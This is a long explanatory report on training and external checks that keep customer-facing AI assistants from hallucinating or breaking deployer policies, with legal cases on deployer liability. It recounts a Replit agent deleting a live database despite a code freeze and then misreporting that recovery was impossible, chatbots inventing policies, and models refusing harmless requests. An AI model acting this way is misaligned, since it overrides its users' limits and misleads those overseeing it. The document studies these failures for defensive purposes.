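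In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried the idea on four leading models of late 2025, using SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. They also tested a simple precaution, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that the answers disagree. Each pair of figures in the table gives the score without the precaution, then the score with it.

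| Model | Accuracy, plain question | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The precaution reduced wrong answers in every model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When errors carried a penalty and the models were told about it, the precaution raised every score. Much of that reversal came from the penalty alone, because the precaution also helped all four models when Kalai and colleagues deducted a point for errors without telling them. Stating the penalty also raised GPT-5's score without the precaution, from 0.05 to 0.18.

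All four models abstained more as the stated target rose, but still too rarely. At penalties of 3 and 9, each scored below zero without the precaution, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them all. Telling a model the stakes in its prompt evidently isn't enough, and Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold.

### Training a model to follow the target

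Explicit Risk Thresholding puts the target in the prompt during training and uses the scoring rule as the reward. When researchers tried it, the model's hallucination rate hardly changed with the target. They blamed the noise from training on many targets at once. Others suspected that a single model lacks the capacity to learn so many levels of risk tolerance.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a more mundane cause in the arithmetic of the training method, which samples a group of answers to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer.

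Suppose a group contains two right answers and two wrong ones. With a target of 0.5, the rewards are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, so subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one. With a target of 0.9, the rewards are 1, 1, −9 and −9. Their average is −4 and their standard deviation is 5, so the results are the same. A penalty of 9 therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1. The size of the penalty can matter only in groups that mix right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

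They removed the division, which leaves ±1 in the first case and ±5 in the second. They then gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets, because without the division, large penalties could dominate training and make it unstable. This scaling multiplies the rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions by the same number, so abstaining is still the better choice in the same cases.

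They tested a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and factual knowledge. As the stated target increased from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. Explicit Risk Thresholding again produced almost no change. So a single model can learn to adjust its caution on request, which had been in doubt. Its accuracy still fell nine points short of the highest target, and a user who asked for 90% reliability would have got no answer to about half the questions.

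That second drawback is easy to overlook when a report shows falling error rates. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a model that refuses every question makes no mistakes. A deployer comparing two models therefore needs to know how many questions each one answered and how often it was wrong.

### Training a model to keep to its documents

An assistant given documents can often answer correctly even when it isn't sure of the answer from memory. It needs to state what the documents support and abstain when they don't contain the answer. *CalibraRL* (2026) treats this as a training problem and discourages both wrong answers and unnecessary abstentions. It measures the model's confidence by the average probability of the tokens in its answer, which avoids generating a second answer or asking the model how sure it is.

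A reward for correct answers does little to discourage unsupported additions. If a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was completed, an assistant may reply 1889, the date in its document, and then add that the work took two years, two months and five days, which isn't in the document. If the reward measures how many words the reply shares with a reference answer, the date earns most of the points and the addition barely lowers the score.

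In *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026) added a penalty based on the model's internal state. Their system uses one open model to reword the question, choose the documents to use and write the answer. Each task has its own small set of trainable parameters, while the rest of the model stays fixed.

The penalty comes from the model's *attention heads*, components that carry information between tokens. Each head outputs a list of numbers for every token. A small classifier, the *critic*, uses the average size of those outputs in selected heads to estimate the risk that the answer is false. The researchers trained the critic on pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a question set about common misconceptions, and then froze it. The reward for all three jobs is the answer's word overlap with the reference, minus a multiple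 of the critic's risk estimate.

The system and several others were tested on RAGTruth with the same documents. The strongest competing system, MMOA-RAG, also trains several cooperating parts, but rewards them only for word overlap. The table shows the share of answers with an unsupported claim.

| System | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 51.3% | 50.4% | 44.3% |
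| MMOA-RAG | 32.0% | 30.3% | 31.0% |
| With the critic's penalty | 21.2% | 24.7% | 27.7% |

The improvement did not come with fewer correct answers. On Qwen3-8B, the average word-overlap score across three test sets rose slightly, from 47.7 to 49.0.

The result is surprisingly good for such a weak critic. Its AUROC on new pairs of true and false answers was only 0.76, and it was never trained to compare an answer with a document. A rough signal may be enough for training because errors in individual estimates can partly cancel out over many examples, whereas a detector in a live product has to judge each answer correctly on its own.

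Even so, the best of the three models made unsupported claims in more than one in five answers, so a deployer would still want a grounding check on its output.

### Teaching a model whose instructions come first

Training for the instruction hierarchy began in 2024, when Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the ranking, which at first had no separate level for developers. They trained models to follow lower-priority requests that were compatible with higher-priority instructions and to ignore those that conflicted, according to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026).

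*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the rule more exactly. Of all possible answers, the model should keep only those that satisfy the highest-ranking instructions. It should then narrow the set with the instructions at each lower level, ignoring any that would leave no answers. At the furniture shop, the system prompt removes every answer that promises a refund. A customer's request for a reply in Spanish narrows what remains, so the model should follow it. A request to promise a refund would leave no answers, so the model should ignore it.

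Developers could use reinforcement learning to teach a model to rank instructions, by generating conversations with conflicting instructions and rewarding the model for obeying the right one. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes several ways this simple version goes wrong.

The model may fail because the higher-ranking instruction is too complicated to carry out, and a low reward is then weak evidence that it ranked the instructions wrongly. The judge model that assigns the rewards may also be wrong. In one example from Guo and colleagues, the system message told the model to label a customer's mood as "positive", "negative" or "neutral" and to output nothing else. A lower-ranking message asked for a capital letter. The model correctly answered "positive", but the judge recorded a violation. Finally, the model may learn a shortcut, such as refusing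 every request that mentions a password. It will then never reveal a password, but it will also refuse harmless questions about them.

The training tasks in IH-Challenge are meant to avoid these problems. Each task has an instruction from a high-ranking role, an empty slot for a message from a lower-ranking role, and a short Python script that checks whether the model's answer obeys the high-ranking instruction. The instructions are deliberately easy, such as including the word "kiwi" or answering only yes or no, and a script can check them without judgment. During training, a second language model fills the slot with a conflicting message and revises it to make a violation more likely.

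Some tasks combine up to six rules. Others require a strictly formatted answer that depends on a text, such as the last city it names. Another set contains requests that look forbidden but aren't, and the model fails if it refuses them. When Guo and colleagues left this set out, the average score on tests for needless refusals fell from 0.950 to 0.831.

They trained GPT-5 Mini on these tasks, mixed with a few ordinary ones to preserve its other abilities. In the first four rows of the table, a higher score means the model handled more of the test conversations correctly.

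| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System instruction conflicts with user request | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer instruction conflicts with user request | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System instruction conflicts with developer instruction | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Harmless requests that look forbidden | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Win rate in chat against OpenAI's older model o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
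| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Conflicts between developer and user matter most to a deployer, because OpenAI treats the deployer's system prompt as a developer message. Violations in these conflicts fell from 17% to 5%. Performance did not improve on conflicts between OpenAI's rules and the deployer's. The perfect score on harmless requests is less impressive than it looks, because the training tasks included very similar requests.

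The last two rows show what got worse. The win rate comes from questions typical of real ChatGPT use, and the preference score measures style. Guo and colleagues describe the losses as slight, and OpenAI lists them under the heading "No capability regressions", which is hard to reconcile with the numbers. A shop whose customers rarely ask for anything forbidden could lose more from less helpful replies than it gains from better instruction-following.

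Guo and colleagues also tried adding safeguards around the model, such as a second copy that rates or rewrites each answer. Some of these made the original GPT-5 Mini more obedient with only a slight loss of ability. After the training, the same safeguards improved obedience less and reduced ability more, and some made the model both less obedient and less capable. This is some of the best evidence for training the model itself. It is weaker evidence against outside checks in general, because the checking model was a copy of the one it checked and probably made similar mistakes.

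### From simple conflicts to business rules

A rule about the word "kiwi" is much simpler than a returns policy. Guo and colleagues deliberately chose easy instructions so that a failure would reveal a problem with ranking, but many business rules are hard to apply. A model that miscounts the chargeable bags in τ-bench's airline tasks breaks the deployer's rule even though the customer never asked it to. Training models to resolve conflicts between instructions may do little to prevent that kind of error.

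The best reply is that the training also raised scores on tests unlike the training tasks. The first three rows of the table cover conversations with several turns and rules that no script can check. Another such test is RealGuardrails, which measures adherence to system prompts. The model therefore seems to have learned something more general than a set of word games.

It is less clear how far this extends to ordinary customers, because the people who wrote those conversations were deliberately trying to make earlier OpenAI models break their rules. A customer who politely asks whether anything can be done about her mattress applies a different kind of pressure. Language models also graded many of these tests, and Guo and colleagues had avoided using them as graders in training because they make mistakes.

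It can be unclear whether a reply follows a realistic rule, as OpenAI's own example shows. A developer instructs a maths tutor to help without giving away the answer, and a student asks for the solution to x² + 2x + 1 = 0. The reply that OpenAI presents as correct rewrites the equation as (x + 1)(x + 1) = 0 and asks what value of x makes this zero. It obeys the instruction, but a strict teacher might object that it leaves the student almost nothing to do. The furniture shop's rule against promising refunds is similarly unclear. A customer might reasonably take "We can usually make an exception" as a promise, though it is not quite one.

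Training sets deal with the risk of a mistaken judge in different ways. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* uses only tasks that a program can carry out. It takes two instructions for processing a text and runs a Python version of each to produce the preferred and the rejected answer. Hiera-Suite, another training set from 2026, uses written grading criteria. These can cover subtler rules, but a person or model has to interpret them, which brings back the risk of error.

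Most deployers who rent a model can't train it themselves to abstain or to rank instructions. They have to wait for the provider's next version and then test whether it follows their rules any better.

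## The case for enforcing rules outside the model

A deployer can block a forbidden refund without waiting for a better model. The furniture shop's assistant can write that a refund is on its way, but money moves only when the shop's software carries out the model's request, so the shop can add a check before that happens. On this view, enforcing a rule that matters should never depend on the acting model following it. The model proposes an action, and ordinary software or a separate verifier allows or blocks it.

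Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, classes broken business rules as failures of the whole system and argues that better prompts and training alone cannot fix them. The proposed remedies range from removing an ability altogether to consulting a second language model.

### Taking the permission away

The strictest method is to give the model no means of performing the action. If the shop's assistant has no function for issuing refunds, it can't issue one by mistake.

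An incident at Replit, a company whose AI agent writes and runs software, shows why a written rule is weaker than one enforced outside the model. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the agent and had declared a freeze, telling it to change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said this should never have been possible, and the company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically. An agent that ignores a freeze while working on the development database then damages only that database. In October 2026 Anthropic similarly suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, after its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real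 websites.

Removing a permission also removes its legitimate uses. A shop whose assistant can't issue refunds needs staff to handle every one. A less restrictive option is to keep the permission but require a person's approval each time it is used. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that looks for calls to sensitive functions in the code an assistant has just written, and pauses until someone approves them. That person has to learn enough about each case to judge it.

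### Code that checks each action

Most deployers want an assistant to make some cancellations and refuse others. Researchers usually test ways to enforce such rules on τ²-bench, which Victor Barres and colleagues released in 2025 as the successor to τ-bench. A language model plays the customer, and the assistant passes a task only if the database ends up in the right state. The benchmark has 50 airline, 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks.

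The airline policy's cancellation rule is useful for comparing the methods. The assistant may cancel a booking if the customer made it within the past 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or travel insurance covers the customer's reason. It must also get the customer's explicit confirmation first.

The cancellation function enforces none of these rules. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that the policy contains two warnings that the booking software does not check them. As *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes, the function therefore carries out any well-formed request, so an assistant can appear to finish a task while leaving a forbidden change in the records.

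*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues at IBM, 2025) describes ToolGuard, a system that generates the missing checks. A language model reads the policy, assigns each rule to the functions it governs, and writes examples of requests that obey or break the rule. An expert can correct these assignments and examples. A model then turns the examples into tests and writes Python code for each rule, revising the code until it passes the tests or reaches the limit on attempts. In the live product, this code runs just before the function it protects. If a request breaks a rule, the software blocks it and sends the assistant an explanation, so that the assistant can change its plan.

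Fixed code is attractive because it gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same request and records. But a language model wrote that code and made mistakes. When GPT-4.1, the best generator, wrote the checks, they passed an average of 82% of the researchers' hand-written tests if people had assigned the rules to functions, and 75% if a model had.

Zwerdling and colleagues tried ToolGuard on 22 of τ-bench's airline tasks. Success on a single attempt rose from 45% to 68.5%, and pass^10 from 23% to 50%. In all 22 tasks, the customer asked for something the policy forbids, so the experiment could not measure how often ToolGuard blocks legitimate actions, which later turned out to be its main weakness. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* already offers ToolGuard as a component for people who build assistants.

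### Why code misses "the customer confirmed"

Suppose a customer booked an economy ticket 18 hours ago and now wants to cancel. The assistant asks her to confirm. She replies, "How much would I get back?" The assistant mistakes this for agreement and requests the cancellation.

A code check can easily enforce the time limit by taking the booking number from the request, looking up the time of the booking and finding that 18 hours is within the limit. The other half of the rule depends on her reply, but the request contains only the booking number and would be identical if she had replied, "Yes, cancel it." A check that receives only the request and the airline's records must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one.

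Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, express this loss as a formula. Let p be the probability that an action complies with the policy, given both the dialogue H and the request A. Suppose a check predicts that probability and we score it by squared error. Leaving out the dialogue then increases the lowest achievable error by

E[Var(p | A)]

which is the average variation in p among requests that look the same. If half of all identical cancellation requests follow a real confirmation and half do not, p is 1 half the time and 0 the other half. The variance is 0.25, which is the error from predicting 50% every time. More elaborate code can't reduce it, because the missing information isn't in the input.

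A deployer could pass the conversation to the code, as ToolGuard's original design does, but the code would still have to interpret what people write. A search for "yes" would accept "Yes, but how much would I get back?" and reject "Go ahead". Adding a field called "confirmed" to the request wouldn't help either, because the acting model would fill it in. It may be better to change the interface so that the airline's software shows the customer the booking with a button to cancel it. Her click would then create a record that simple code can check.

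### Policies translated into logic

A developer can also write the policy as logical formulas and check actions against it with a *solver*, a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) does this for τ²-bench's airline policy, using the Z3 solver. Before each action, a language model extracts the relevant facts from the request and the conversation, such as the time since booking. The solver then tests whether "this cancellation is permissible" is consistent with those facts and the policy. If not, the software blocks the action and returns the conflicting conditions to the assistant.

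The difficulty is in writing the formulas. When the researchers asked a language model to write them directly, it made syntax errors and left out rules. Amazon's Automated Reasoning tool did better. It produced about 600 lines that covered roughly 95% of the policy, by a judge model's estimate. Yet its version of the cancellation rule was too loose. In simplified form, it stated:

booked within 24 hours → cancellation permissible

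Nothing follows from this formula about a customer who booked 40 hours ago. "Cancellation permissible" does not contradict it, so the solver approves. A person reading the policy understands that the listed conditions are the only ones, but the formula has to state this:

cancellation permissible ↔ (booked within 24 hours) or (airline cancelled) or (business class) or (insurance covers the reason)

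Winston and colleagues repaired such rules by hand, partly by running the benchmark to see where the rules failed. They therefore adjusted the formulas on the same tasks they used for the final test, which probably inflated the results. For another system, *Soteria* (2026), formalising each tested policy took only a few hours, but its developers also had to correct wrongly encoded rules while auditing their results.

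The solver reduced the share of the assistant's changes to records that were wrong from about half to 29%, but the assistant also made fewer correct changes, and overall success hardly changed. The assistant did become more consistent. Its success rate fell by 26% between pass^1 and pass^4, compared with 40% without the solver.

The solver's reasoning is exact, but a language model supplies its facts. If that model records the question "How much would I get back?" as a confirmation, the solver will approve the cancellation.

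### Rules about earlier events

Some rules concern a series of actions. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) argues that a workflow can pass a check at every step and still break the policy. Suppose the furniture shop lets its assistant refund up to $100 per order without approval. Three refunds of $80 on the same order would each pass a check on the amount, even though they total $240.

To enforce such rules, the software needs a record of what has already happened. PCAS, which its developers have since revised and renamed FORGE, stores every message, function call and result as an event, and links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*). Before an action goes ahead, a monitor applies rules written in Datalog, a logic-based language for querying databases, to this history. A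 rule can require, for example, that the assistant look up a booking before cancelling it. The monitor's median response time in the airline tests was under a millisecond.

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action the rules forbid will never run, as long as the monitor intercepts every relevant action and the history is accurate. They don't guarantee that the Datalog rules match the written policy, and the method doesn't solve the problem of interpreting what customers write. According to Kang and colleagues, the published airline rules for PCAS check messages for listed keywords, so an unexpected phrasing can defeat them.

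An early version of the work reported that policy compliance rose from 48% to 93%, a figure that *Before the Tool Call* (2026) repeats. The revised paper instead measures how many τ²-bench tasks the assistants complete. These are the airline results:

| Model | pass^4 without FORGE | pass^4 with FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76% | 68% |
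| Average | 58% | 67.3% |

Claude's gain and Gemini's loss cancel out, so all of the average improvement comes from GPT-5.2. With 50 tasks, an eight-point change is only four tasks, and either of the smaller changes could be chance. The retail average rose less, from 71.9% to 74.6%. The monitor seems to help most when the model breaks many rules without it.

### A verifier that reads the conversation

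PolicyGuard, which Kang and colleagues introduced in June 2026, has a second language model decide whether to allow each change the assistant tries to make to a record. This verifier receives the proposed action, the full policy, the conversation so far and a checklist for the function involved, which a language model wrote in advance. The verifier marks each requirement as met or not met, then approves or blocks the action. Its instructions are to trust facts from the airline's records over the customer's claims. If it blocks the action, it sends the assistant one to three sentences explaining what is missing.

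The verifier should find that the customer who booked 18 hours ago is within the time limit but hasn't confirmed the cancellation. It would block the cancellation and prompt the assistant to answer her question about the refund, then ask again for confirmation. The code check would have let the same request through.

The test ran each of τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks four times. Each assistant and its verifier used the same model, so the gains could not come from a stronger verifier. The table shows pass^4.

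| Model | No external check | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

A verifier like PolicyGuard can stop a wrong action, but it does much less to help an assistant find the right one. PolicyGuard's gains came almost entirely from the 24 tasks where the right response is to turn the customer down. With PolicyGuard, all three models refused in every trial of these tasks. The other 26 tasks require the assistant to change a record. GPT 5.4 completed only five of these in all four trials, with or without PolicyGuard. Gemini stayed at six, and Claude rose from 13 to 15.

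When the researchers removed the conversation from a simpler version of the verifier, GPT 5.4 failed all 104 attempts at the tasks that required a change, compared with a 26% success rate when the conversation was included. A separate verifier also seems to matter, since GPT 5.4 reached only 0.50 when it reviewed its own proposed actions with the same policy and checklist.

PolicyGuard added an average of 13 seconds to each conversation with GPT 5.4 and 45 seconds with Gemini, at an extra cost of about one cent. A smaller verifier, GPT 5.4-mini, removed nearly all of the delay for GPT 5.4 but cut the improvement in pass^4 from 12 points to 6.

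### Blocking legitimate actions

ToolGuard lowered pass^4 for two of the three models because it blocked too many actions that the policy permits. Of the 26 tasks that required a change, Claude reliably completed 13 without ToolGuard and five with it. ToolGuard blocked between 71% and 79% of all attempted changes, compared with 37% to 58% for PolicyGuard. An assistant can try again after a block, but a fixed error message gives it little idea of what to do differently. At a real airline, many customers whose changes were blocked would end up waiting for a human agent.

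This comparison may be unfair to ToolGuard. PolicyGuard's developers ran it, and the checks they used did not receive the conversation, although ToolGuard's original design lets them. The results are therefore better evidence against checks that use only the request than against coded checks in general.

PolicyGuard also blocks legitimate actions. In one task, a customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the Gemini verifier rejected this because it was not the literal word "yes". Gemini completed that task in all four trials without a verifier, but only once with a verifier. The checklists contain errors too. Of the policy's 43 requirements, the researchers found 34 stated exactly, eight stated partly and one missing. They also found a baggage allowance listed as three bags instead of four.

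### How far to trust the benchmark

A gain of 12 points on 50 tasks is a difference of six tasks. To get a firmer result, Kang and colleagues pooled the three models. In 20 combinations of task and model, the assistant passed with PolicyGuard and failed without it, and in five the reverse happened (p = 0.003). The count was 13 to 0 on the refusal tasks and 7 to 5 on the tasks that required a change, and chance could easily explain the second difference. Each task can count up to three times, once for each model, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

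The evidence for individual models is weaker still. The 95% interval for Gemini's gain runs from 0 to 26 points. Claude gained only three tasks, so the researchers ran four more trials and found that its success rate rose by an average of 4 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 7.5. Outside the airline tasks, they tested only GPT 5.4, and PolicyGuard gained one task out of 114 in both retail and telecom.

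The benchmark also has faults. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, August 2026) examined τ³-bench, a newer version that corrects some flawed tasks. It used two judge models to identify which items of the airline policy each task challenges by having the customer ask for something the policy rules out. One judge found that 31% of the policy's items were challenged by at least three tasks, and the other found 46%. A good score therefore reveals little about how an assistant handles the remaining rules. These figures probably exaggerate the gap, because Koren and colleagues told the judges to ignore most rules about identification and confirmation. Still, a deployer would be unwise to assume that an assistant with perfect refusals on 24 tasks will do as well under the deployer's own policy.

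### Steps skipped before the action

A check that runs only when the assistant changes a record cannot catch a mistake made earlier. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the assistant often has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do on the phone and verify that it worked. The assistant may never change a record, which explains why PolicyGuard barely helped on these tasks.

A follow-up, *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), turns each policy into a graph of steps. Before every reply, a verifier locates the customer's request in the graph and gives the assistant the next step. With GPT 5.4, pass^4 on the telecom tasks rose from 0.19 to 0.61. On the airline tasks it reached 0.62, slightly above PolicyGuard's 0.58, although the assistant no longer refused correctly in every trial.

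PolicyGuide is less strict than the other methods. It blocks the first unauthorised change after each customer message, but if the assistant ignores the advice and immediately repeats the request, the change goes through. It improves reliability by guiding the model, so it still depends partly on the model following that guidance.

### Answers that involve no action

Critics can fairly object that much of what an assistant does is talk. When it tells the mattress customer that the shop allows a week's grace, it calls no function, so there is nothing to intercept. PolicyGuard also does not check an assistant that promises a refund without trying to issue one. A deployer could run the verifier on every reply, but replies would take longer and there would be more false alarms.

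Estimates of how many rules ordinary code can handle vary. Kang and colleagues classify 29 of the airline policy's 43 requirements as dependent on the conversation or an earlier look-up. In their catalogue, 10 of the 29 need only a look-up, which code can do itself, so 19 depend on the conversation. *PROBE* (2026) describes a simulated booking service in which fixed code could check 16 of 20 rules. The other four, including rules about explicit confirmation and suggesting round trips, needed a judge model. The service's designers wrote the rules with automatic checks in mind, but few company handbooks are written that way.

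AWS's *Prove it part 2* recommends two services that Amazon sells, Automated Reasoning checks for what a model tells customers and AgentCore Policy for the actions it takes. Automated Reasoning checks could test a statement such as "you can still return this" against a formula for the return limit. But they have to translate the sentence into logic first, and no formula determines whether "We can usually make an exception" is a promise.

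The most convincing answer to the objection is to let the model write less. The furniture shop's software can calculate from the order date that the customer is five days late and insert that result into a fixed sentence. Yelp's prewritten responses for cancellations work similarly. The model still has to understand the question, but it no longer states the rule. This suits return limits, fees and refunds, where an invented answer also does the most harm. It does not suit the open-ended questions for which companies adopted language models. For those, the deployer has to rely on grounding checks and the model's training. If both fail, a check on refunds will still stop the payment, but the customer will already have read the promise.

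## The case for holding the deployer responsible

When an assistant promises a refund that the shop's software then rejects, several courts and some legal and technical scholars would make the deployer bear the cost. They expect some errors to get past any combination of training and checks. They argue that the deployer must answer for those errors, and decide where a person should check the output, because it chose to put the system in front of customers.

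### Proofs that some errors must remain

Three theoretical results are often cited for the first premise. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli imagine a list of every possible language model and a list of every possible question. They choose the right answers so that every model gets some of them wrong. The right answer to question 1 is anything except model 1's output. The right answer to question 2 differs from the outputs of models 1 and 2, and so on. Model 50 is therefore wrong on question 50 and every question after it. Xu and colleagues conclude that models should not make safety-critical decisions without human control.

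The proof is valid, but it depends on right answers chosen to make the models fail. It doesn't show that a furniture shop's return rules are like that, or how often a model will get them wrong. It also assumes that each question has exactly one right answer and counts every other output, including "I don't know", as a hallucination.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) is closer to real models. It proves an earlier form of the result about birthdays and other facts that appear only once in the training text. It assumes a *calibrated* model, one that produces statements about as often as similar statements occur in real text. Such a model must sometimes produce factual claims that were not in its training text, and nearly all of them will be false, because there are far more false possibilities than true ones. Kalai and Vempala point out that this gives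 no reason for models to invent references to books and articles, because most references appear many times in the training text.

The third result, proved by Karbasi, Montasser and colleagues in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), is that for most collections of possible truths, a detector that has seen only true statements can never learn to tell whether a model hallucinates. If a detector has seen genuine order numbers from 1 to 1,000 and a model produces 1,001, that number may be false, or it may be a genuine one that hasn't come up yet. More examples only move the problem to a higher number. Karbasi and colleagues also prove that the task becomes possible if the detector learns from false statements labelled as false, though they set no limit on how many examples it needs. The impossibility result doesn't apply to detectors like LettuceDetect,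 because they learn from labelled errors and compare an answer with a document.

The usual reply to the first two results is that a model can abstain, like the database program that Kalai and colleagues described in 2025. Abstaining breaks calibration, but it isn't a hallucination in the ordinary sense. The theory therefore shows that avoiding invention leaves some questions unanswered, which most deployers are reluctant to accept, but not that a support assistant must invent policies. The case for holding deployers responsible rests only on the weaker premise that the systems they actually deploy make mistakes, which nobody disputes.

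### Chatbots that misstated their own company's rules

In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot gave a wrong answer to Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But under the policy on the airline's own page, which the reply linked to, requests made after travel were not covered. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36, and the airline refused a partial refund.

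In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. The tribunal called the first argument "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It rejected the second because the airline couldn't explain why customers should have to check one part of its site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

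The decision is narrower than its fame suggests. Within days, the legal scholar Hedley (2024) called it low-level and rather superficially analysed in a mailing-list post headed *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have been a language model. The tribunal also found the airline negligent, meaning that it had failed to take reasonable care, so a company that could prove it had checked the chatbot's answers against its own policy pages might have won.

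A German appeal court has since reached a similar result. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a cosmetic-treatment company run by two doctors. The chatbot falsely called the doctors specialists in aesthetic medicine or in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The defence argued that the chatbot was a third party, but the Higher Regional Court of Hamm banned the false claims and held the doctors responsible for them, regardless of the data used to train or ground the chatbot. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. In California, a 2025 law called AB 316 prevents companies from arguing that an AI system they developed, modified or used caused the harm autonomously.

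Customers can also punish a company without going to court. In April 2025, users of the code editor Cursor found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them emailed support and received a reply signed "Sam", which said that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. There was no such policy. Sam was an AI system, and the logouts were caused by a change intended to make sessions more secure. By the time the company corrected the claim, users had repeated it on Reddit and Hacker News, and some had said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised, refunded the customer who had written in, and said that the company would label AI-written support emails.

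A grounding check that required support for each claim should have flagged Sam's reply, because no document could have contained the policy. A person who knew the product would probably have caught it too.

### False statements about other people

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes above the ordinary search results. In January 2026, someone searched for the German bookseller Verlagshaus24 with the word for "scam", which Google's search box had suggested. The overview began with "Yes", described the bookseller as known for dubious business practices, connected it with two other companies, and stated that it trapped customers in subscriptions. The first cited source was a law firm's warning about a different business, and none of the cited pages connected the bookseller with the two companies.

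Two publishing companies sued Google, and LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled mostly in their favour on 28 May. Google argued that a search engine only displays other people's information, so it had to act only after someone notified it of an obvious violation. It also argued that users know they must check AI answers and can do so through the links. The court held that the overview was Google's own statement, because the overview had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared in none of the sources. Google could at least have compared the text with the pages behind it, and had not done so even after the publishers complained. The court added that an overview would be much less useful if readers had to open every link to check it.

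That comparison is essentially a grounding check, so the ruling supports checking answers as well as holding the deployer responsible. A weak detector might still have failed, because the law firm's warning did contain many of the accusations, but it was about someone else.

The order bars Google from repeating the statements and sets a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It awards no damages, and under German law this kind of order doesn't require proof of fault. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. Google says its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reports that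 the company will appeal.

The Chinese search company Baidu lost a similar case. In September 2024 its "AI answer" stated that Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, had received three years in prison for causing an explosion, and displayed a photograph of him in his robes. Baidu argued that hallucinations were unforeseeable at that stage of the technology and that the law should treat it as a neutral provider. The courts found Baidu at fault because its system had combined the text and the photograph into new content. Li had sought more than 450,000 yuan but couldn't prove his losses, so the courts ordered only a written apology, according to Sina's *“AI hallucination” invents a crime, platform held responsible* (2026).

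The answer may have been faithful to its source. A screenshot shows a link to a criminal judgment against someone named Li Xiaoliang, and Baidu told the appeal court that its model had matched the lawyer's photograph to a page about someone else with the same name. According to Sina's account, which comes from a court newspaper, no such judgment exists. If it does exist, a text-only grounding check would probably have passed the answer.

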